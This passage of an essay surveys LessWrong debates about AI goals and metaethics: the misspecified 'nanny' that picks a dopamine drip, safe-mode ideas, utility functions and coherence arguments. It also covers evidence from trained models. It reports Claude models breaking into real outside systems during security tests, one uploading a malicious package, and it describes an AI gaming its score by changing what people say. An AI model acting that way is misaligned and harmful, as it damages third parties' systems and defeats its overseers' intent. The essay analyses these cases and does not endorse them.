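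Opponents replied that there was no contradiction. One asked what was "logically wrong" with getting strawberries off a plant by burning them. An AI may know that people normally pick strawberries and eat them, but this is just another fact about people unless something in the AI makes it care. Another participant compared this to humans, who know that natural selection favored traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, yet happily frustrate that "aim" whenever it conflicts with what they want.

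The answer was that the contradiction in Loosemore's scenario is between a definition of happiness hardcoded in the AI's goal system and what the AI has since learned about happiness. This narrows the disagreement. If the designers coded the goal only as "raise dopamine", the AI's knowledge doesn't contradict it. If they somehow coded it as "make people happy, which means raising dopamine", the AI has learned that the second half is false. Whether the AI acts on this depends on how the designers connected the two halves.

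### Two designs for a nanny

Suppose we build two versions of the nanny. The first scores each plan by a fixed definition of happiness, which is how much dopamine the plan produces. The second scores each plan by a concept of happiness built from everything it has learned about people. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Plan | Dopamine score | AI's learned estimate of happiness | Actual happiness |
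|---|---|---|---|
| Better medicine and housing | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Dopamine drip | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Strange plan that the AI misjudges | 90 | 95 | 10 |

The first design chooses the drip. It can accurately report that people will be miserable by their own standards, but it doesn't use the estimate of 5 in its decision. This design is Bensinger's genie, and it is coherent.

The second design rejects the drip, as Loosemore and the objectors would expect. It would choose medicine and housing if only the first two plans existed, but it chooses the strange plan because its concept of happiness is wrong in that one case. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the smiley faces when he argued that even a million training examples may not rule out a bizarre case that none of them includes. Such errors needn't be common to determine the AI's choice. If the AI overrates one plan in a thousand by enough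 to put it on top, picking at random would select that plan 0.1% of the time, but searching for the highest score would select it every time.

The AI could also learn the wrong concept. If it learns that happiness is whatever people call happiness, it could raise its score by changing what people say. Designers who choose the second method don't have to write out a definition of happiness, but they do have to make sure the AI's goal refers to the concept they had in mind.

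One suggestion in the thread, credited to Loosemore, was that an AI could enter a safe mode when it found a contradiction. In the example, we could tell the first design to stop whenever the two scores differ by more than 30. The drip has a gap of 95, so the AI stops and waits for its makers. But if it instead rejects the drip and moves on to the next-best plan, it carries out the strange plan, whose gap is only 5. The safe mode misses cases where the goal and the AI's knowledge are both wrong, because it only detects disagreements between them.

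A safe mode can also be too sensitive. One skeptic asked how to stop the AI from deciding that immortality contradicts "everything it knows about death" and refusing to help with aging. A safety feature also has to override the machine's ostensible purpose, as an off switch does. Loosemore proposed making friendliness an instrumental goal under a long, "vague and generous" final goal, so that the AI could revise friendliness if it caused trouble. The other commenter replied that if friendliness overrode all other instrumental goals, an error in coding it could still kill everyone. Loosemore said he didn't think goals written as sentences worked anyway, and would rather give no goal special status and rely on a very large number of constraints.

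### Does an AI need a utility function?

Both versions of the nanny choose whichever plan scores highest, and Loosemore objected to this part of the model too. In the discussion of his paper, he said that talk of a badly made utility function already assumes that the AI has one, and that this assumption has enormous implications for how the rest of its motivation works. In a later thread, a commenter called this assumption the "Ubiquitous Utility Function" and said that only a few real architectures fit it.

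Their opponent answered that an AI can be dangerous without a separate module containing a goal. For example, someone might ask an obedient AI to have as many paperclips as possible on their desk in three hours. The critic replied that you could tell such an AI to stop at any time, and that an AI designed oddly enough to cause a disaster was possible but unlikely, like a car without brakes. The opponent answered that in the first version of the story they had seen, the programmer asks for the paperclips by the next morning and then goes to bed. They also thought the worry would be reasonable even if only 1% of plausible designs led to disaster. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that disaster is likely.

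Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, addressed the theory behind the model in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He answered the common argument that an intelligent agent must behave as if it were maximizing expected utility by pointing out that we can describe *any* behavior this way. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Knowing only that an agent is intelligent, or that we can model it as a maximizer, therefore doesn't tell us that it has goals. Shah did expect that an AI that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function would usually be goal-driven.

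In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace disagreed with Shah about what follows, arguing that coherence creates pressure toward goal-directed behavior even if it doesn't guarantee it. Her claim is compatible with Shah's, since a pressure can exist without always producing its effect. For step 3 of the argument for AI risk, this means that a utility maximizer is a possible result of AI development, and perhaps one that some systems will drift toward, but it can't be assumed from intelligence alone.

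A separate LessWrong comment about Bostrom's work describes a program that finds a good action within whatever domain people give it and has no preferences about the universe as a whole. The commenter still considered it dangerous, because anyone could ask it to optimize the universe.

### Evidence from trained models

Large language models made the question less hypothetical. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that GPT-4 could already judge whether outcomes were good about as well as most people. He took this as evidence that specifying human values was easier than MIRI's older writings had suggested. Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them.

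On that point Bensinger's essay supports them, but it also relies on the seed AI being too simple to understand what its programmers mean when they set its goals. Language models acquire much of their understanding of human concepts before developers train them to be helpful or ethical. Developers can therefore refer to concepts the model already has, which is closer to the case of the second nanny than the first, but they still have to get the model to act on the right concepts.

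Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways of doing this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to nearly zero, even though giving advice is different from facing a dilemma yourself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved a model's results on the test but not on separate audits. These results count against the view that a model's ethical knowledge and its conduct are unconnected. They also support Bensinger, since understanding ethics was not enough to make the models behave well, and how much their behavior improved depended on the training.

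*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different failure. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

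The models had a false instruction and gave too little weight to the evidence against it. This differs somewhat from Bensinger's genie, which knows exactly what it is doing. Their behavior is much closer to the habit that Loosemore thought would keep an AI from ever becoming dangerous, but they were still capable enough to break into real systems.

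## Objections to Yudkowsky's metaethics and to LessWrong's view of philosophy

Step 4 of the argument for AI risk, that makers have to give an AI good goals in advance, draws some support from Yudkowsky's metaethics, his view of what moral claims mean and what makes them true. He set it out in 2008 in essays known as the metaethics sequence. So many readers misunderstood the sequence that Hallquist started a thread about the problem. That thread led to his post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*.

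### What "right" refers to

On Yudkowsky's account, "right" refers to a fixed and complicated set of things that humans value, such as life, happiness and fun. Our values determine which things the word refers to, but it refers to the things themselves, not to anyone's opinion of them. If a pill made everyone want to eat babies, Yudkowsky would say that eating babies was still wrong and that people had stopped caring about what is right, whereas a simple relativist would have to say that it had become right. When a critic suggested that we should follow our own preferences just because we prefer them, Yudkowsky answered that the real reason is that children shouldn't die, and should live and be happy. He pointed out that this answer doesn't mention humans.

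In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky argued that we shouldn't expect to find a stone tablet in the universe that makes moral claims true. He relied on the Euthyphro dilemma, an ancient Greek puzzle about whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Most people don't believe that slaughtering babies would become good if God commanded it, so they can't think that goodness comes from God's commands. Likewise, recarving the tablet wouldn't make murder good. The same argument counts against basing morality on whatever people currently approve of, which is why Yudkowsky needs the reference of "right" to stay fixed.

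Under this theory, Clippy can study us until it uses the word "right" as accurately as we do, and then keep making paperclips without being mistaken about anything. A commenter under Hallquist's post wrote that Clippy knows what it should do but cares instead about what it "clippyshould" do.

### Is it relativism?

TheAncientGeek objected that if morality "is" human value, the fact that "humans vary in their values" makes the theory look like relativism, the view that what is right depends on whose standards we use. They wrote that Yudkowsky's theory was neither clearly relativism nor clearly something else, and that it confused people because they expected a metaethical theory to settle this.

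This is a fair complaint. Suppose Ann thinks it is right to lie to comfort a dying friend, Ben thinks it is wrong, and they would still disagree after learning every relevant fact and thinking about it for years. If "right" refers to each speaker's own values, both are correct and they aren't really disagreeing. If it refers to values that all humans share, they can't both be correct, but there may be no shared answer. One critic noted that Yudkowsky was more optimistic than most relativists about how much people's values would agree after reflection. He may have been right, but the extent of that agreement is a matter of human psychology, and a theory of what "right" means can't guarantee it.

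Yudkowsky called his metaethics "real and objective, just not universal". His defenders argued that because the reference of "right" is fixed, no vote or change of mood can alter whether murder is wrong. One commenter compared this to two friends who draw the line between blonde and brown hair at slightly different shades. Whether someone is blonde is an objective fact in either friend's sense of the word. The commenter accepted that "good" is objective in this way but thought that calling it objective would mislead most listeners. If "good" has one objective meaning for one person and a different one for another, the commenter argued, it is clearer to say that it has no objective definition.

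Fixing the reference of "right" keeps morality from changing whenever opinions do, but it doesn't explain why my values have a better claim to the word than yours. Another critic objected that the theory makes us implausibly infallible, because if my deepest values determine what "right" means, I can know without any investigation that they are right.

### A machine that computes what you should do

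TheAncientGeek argued about objectivity at greater length with an opponent who was apparently the commenter blacktrance. The opponent imagined a machine that takes a person's values and calculates what that person should do. The machine might give TheAncientGeek and blacktrance different answers, but the opponent considered it objective because it performs the same calculation for everyone. TheAncientGeek replied that "true for me but not for you" is exactly what people mean by "subjective". The opponent answered that people have different heights, and nobody concludes that height is subjective.

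The reply was that a statement about Ann can depend on facts about Ann without being subjective. A statement is subjective when it is about something else but is true for Ann and false for Ben. For example, "Ann is six feet tall" is true whoever considers it, but "burning down Ben's house is right" would be true for Ann and false for Ben if each consulted only their own values. On this view, only actions that affect other people are morally relevant, so a machine that uses only Ann's values is telling her how to get what she wants rather than what is moral.

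The opponent said that the machine does consider other people, because their preferences are part of the state of the world, but added that we take rocks into account in this sense too. The opponent accepted that whether Ben's welfare counts for anything would still depend on Ann's values, writing that "If I'm Clippy, then I shouldn't" take your well-being into account.

Yudkowsky's theory implies the opposite, that Clippy *should* take our well-being into account and knows this, but doesn't care. Both theories tie morality to values and predict that Clippy will make paperclips, but they differ on whether "should" means something different for each agent. TheAncientGeek therefore had good reason to ask which kind of theory Yudkowsky was offering.

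In another exchange, someone suggested that goodness is intrinsic. You can tell that a shape is a triangle by looking at it, but to tell whether a key opens a lock you also need to know about the lock. The person thought goodness was like being a triangle, because you can assess a state of affairs without simulating anything else. TheAncientGeek asked whether this was "goodness-to-you or the objective goodness", and said that the opposite of "relative" is "absolute" or "objective", not "intrinsic". The key example supports this point, because whether a key opens a lock isn't intrinsic to the key but is the same for everyone who tries it. Similarly, someone can judge a painting without considering anything else, and their verdict may still depend on their taste.

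### One morality or many

In the discussion under Hallquist's post, a commenter imagined that humans had only ever spoken one language and called it "the Language". Aliens arrive who communicate with structured noises that sound nothing like it, and philosophers argue about whether the aliens have the Language. The aliens don't if the name refers to the humans' particular language, which philosophers call a token, but they do if it refers to the kind of thing that language is, which philosophers call a type.

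The commenter thought "morality" had the same ambiguity. If it means our particular set of values, Clippy knows what is moral and doesn't care. If it means values in general, Clippy has a morality in which paperclips are good. The commenter summarized Yudkowsky's metaethics as a decision to use "morality" for the token (our particular set of values), and saw no problem with this because we can use "values" for the type (values in general).

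Someone objected that some values are immoral and others have nothing to do with morality. This is a good objection, because wanting to finish a stamp collection isn't a moral code. We could reserve "morality" for rules about how agents treat one another, which would still allow for many moralities but exclude Clippy's love of paperclips. This narrower sense is closer to what TheAncientGeek meant when they argued that agents who live together and can hurt each other will need some kind of morality.

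### Definitions and theories

Participants in the same thread argued at length about whether an account of morality is a definition or a theory. One of them, a programmer, proposed that our moral sense is an attempt to calculate how we would want people to behave if we had no personal stake. A critic liked this proposal but called it a theory, saying a definition shouldn't tell us anything so substantial. The programmer asked what could define a function that calculates the morality of a behavior, other than the function's contents.

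The critic answered that many different programs can sort a list. We can define sorting as putting a list in order without choosing one of these programs, and we need that definition to recognize when a program has sorted a list wrongly. Similarly, people with rival theories of morality need a rough shared idea of what the theories are about. If everything people said about morality were part of their definition of it, they would never disagree about it and would only talk past each other.

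The programmer replied that people often recognize things they can't define. Plato's students agreed to define "man" as a featherless biped, but that wasn't what they had in mind when they talked about men. The programmer thought that to find out what we mean by "morality", we have to work out what our brains are calculating when something strikes us as wrong. When the critic asked whether our brains could be mistaken, the programmer agreed that they could, if we estimated our impartial preferences badly. The critic answered that we then can't learn what morality is just by watching brains attempt the calculation, because we also need to know what they are trying to calculate.

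This is the critic's best point, though it may not be decisive. A child makes mistakes in long division, but a careful observer could probably infer the correct method from what the child usually does and which mistakes the child corrects. People also correct their moral judgments, and the corrections are evidence of what they are aiming at. It is less clear that everyone's corrections would lead to the same moral judgments.

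If "morality is what humans value" is a definition, anyone who wonders whether Clippy might be morally right has misunderstood the word "morality". If it is a theory, the question makes sense, and Yudkowsky's defenders need to give reasons for answering no.

### What follows for an AI

If morality is a particular set of human values, an AI can't deduce it from logic alone, just as it couldn't deduce French vocabulary that way. Someone would have to write the values down, or the AI would have to learn them from people. If it learned them, TheAncientGeek's question about whether we mean individual or collective values would become practical, because engineers would have to decide whose judgments the AI should learn from and what it should do when people disagree.

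If a mind can discover morality, engineers may not need to program all of it into an AI. A commenter under Hallquist's post suggested programming in the type and letting the AI work out the details, since nobody thinks a theorem prover needs to start with all known mathematics. But this requires more than moral realism. Another LessWrong commenter used "strong moral realism" for the view that almost any being with enough computing power and scientific knowledge would agree on how the universe ought to be and would help make it that way. If that is true, a sufficiently capable Clippy would give up paperclips. The commenter thought that most philosophers who call themselves realists don't hold a view this strong. If only a weaker form of realism is true, engineers would still have to make their AI care about the moral truths it found.

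### Assumptions that nothing supports

TheAncientGeek also thought LessWrong was unfair to philosophers. Members often complained that philosophers rely on intuition, and one wrote that analytic philosophy's problem was that it had rested mostly on intuition. TheAncientGeek answered that philosophers appeal to intuition because they have found they can't avoid it. If you keep asking what supports a claim, you eventually reach something with no further support. "An unfounded foundation is what philosophers mean by 'intuition'", they wrote. They also argued that most people can work out the consequences of their assumptions correctly, so disagreements are likely to come from the assumptions themselves, and philosophers save time by going straight to them.

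They argued that this applies to science too. Scientists' training encourages them to build on logic, mathematics and observation instead of asking what justifies them. But you need another method to judge any method of finding the truth, so nobody can start without assumptions. Empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from observation, assumes that if you can see something, it is there. You can't test this assumption by looking, because an evil genie or a computer simulation that was deceiving you would also control what you saw.

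Another commenter agreed that we are stuck with some basic intuitions, such as that other people exist and that effects have causes, and suggested that relying on them is a bit like believing in magic. TheAncientGeek replied that we don't know that these intuitions work at all, and that they are "just unavoidable."

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects philosophy because it rests on unproven assumptions. Hallquist made a similar point when he compared the problem of justifying induction with that of justifying logic. But it doesn't follow that all intuitions deserve equal trust. A critic of philosophers might accept assumptions we can't do without, such as that our senses are roughly reliable, and still want fewer of those we can easily do without, such as snap judgments about strange thought experiments.

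TheAncientGeek's definition also isn't standard among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that intuitions are beliefs and quotes David Lewis, who called them "simply opinions", some commonsensical and some sophisticated. Many opinions have reasons behind them, so on Lewis's account an intuition needn't be a foundation.

### Many worlds and beliefs that pay rent

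Yudkowsky taught that beliefs should "pay rent", meaning they should lead you to expect particular experiences. TheAncientGeek thought this rule was hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's support for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wave function, which can combine several possible outcomes. When we measure the system, we see only one of them. On collapse accounts, measurement changes the wave function so that only the observed outcome remains. On the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses and every outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality. We see the one in our branch.

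TheAncientGeek wrote that because there are several interpretations, testing quantum mechanics can't show that one of them is better than the others, so the arguments for a favorite "are not going to be, and have not been, empirical". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some evidence E,

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

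If both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the term in the first square brackets is 1. Someone who starts out thinking many-worlds is three times as likely as a rival with identical predictions will still think so after a million experiments.

A defender of many-worlds replied that experiments can distinguish it from collapse. TheAncientGeek answered that experiments can't distinguish *interpretations*, by definition, but might be able to test collapse theories such as GRW. GRW, named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, changes the equations so that wave functions occasionally collapse at random, and its predictions therefore differ slightly from those of ordinary quantum mechanics. Much of this dispute is about words. If experimenters detected GRW's collapses, that would count heavily against many-worlds, but no experiment can distinguish many-worlds from an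 interpretation that makes all the same predictions.

Another skeptic in the thread objected to the claim that many-worlds is as testable as quantum mechanics. The skeptic argued that a Catholic might say evolution is how God unfolds creation, but that doesn't make the evidence for evolution evidence for God. The skeptic didn't mind people preferring many-worlds if it helped them think, but considered the preference a matter of taste. The defender answered that we should prefer simpler theories, and that many-worlds is simpler because it uses the same wave function and equation as other interpretations but leaves out the collapse.

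TheAncientGeek thought this left out the assumption of a "preferred basis". We can divide a wave function into parts in many ways, just as we can describe a diagonal walk by its distances north and east or by distances along another pair of directions. Only some divisions give parts that look like ordinary worlds, and a believer in many-worlds needs a reason to use those. Someone replied that the preferred basis is an observed fact rather than an extra assumption, since the world wouldn't look so ordinary at human scale without it, and that collapse theories would have the same difficulty. Many physicists think that decoherence, the effect of a system's interaction with its surroundings, explains which division to use. If they are right, TheAncientGeek's objection is much weaker.

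The defender also gave an example of why untestable beliefs can matter. Suppose your ancestors launched a spaceship that is now so far away that you and it can no longer affect each other. You cannot observe whether it still exists or vanished when it passed the point of no return. But if you are designing the next ship, your belief about this determines whether you bother to make the life support last. The skeptic replied that you could keep a copy of the ship near Earth and see how it aged. From that you would learn about wear and tear, but not whether distant ships vanish.

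The spaceship is a good argument for having opinions about things we can't observe, but it also changes the rule that beliefs must make predictions. When someone said that hard-to-test philosophical questions sometimes matter a lot for our decisions, TheAncientGeek answered that guiding decisions is itself a way for a belief to pay rent, even if it predicts nothing. If so, people can't dismiss a moral or philosophical claim merely because it predicts nothing, and have to consider the arguments for it.

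### Bayesianism

LessWrong's answer to untestable questions relies heavily on Bayesianism, the view that rational belief consists of probabilities revised by Bayes' rule. It is unclear whether TheAncientGeek criticized Bayesianism itself. They remarked that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that uses Bayes' rule, but someone could agree and still use the rule for ordinary problems.

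Other people did criticize LessWrong's Bayesianism. One commenter on *leaving lesswrong for a more rational life*, a departing member's post, wrote that the conflict between Bayesian and frequentist statistics existed mostly in Yudkowsky's mind. (Frequentists interpret a probability as how often something happens in the long run, and Bayesians as a degree of belief.) The commenter said that working statisticians use probability both ways. A reply described a professional statistician who uses both but thinks they really differ, because each fails in some cases that the other handles well.

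Someone in the same discussion suspected that people worried about AI got their picture of extreme intelligence from Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction. A defender of MIRI answered that nobody there got their fear that an AI might deceive its programmers from staring at the AIXI equation. The defender granted that AIXI wasn't quite the right mathematics, but thought it was precise enough to let people discuss something more definite than their competing intuitions.
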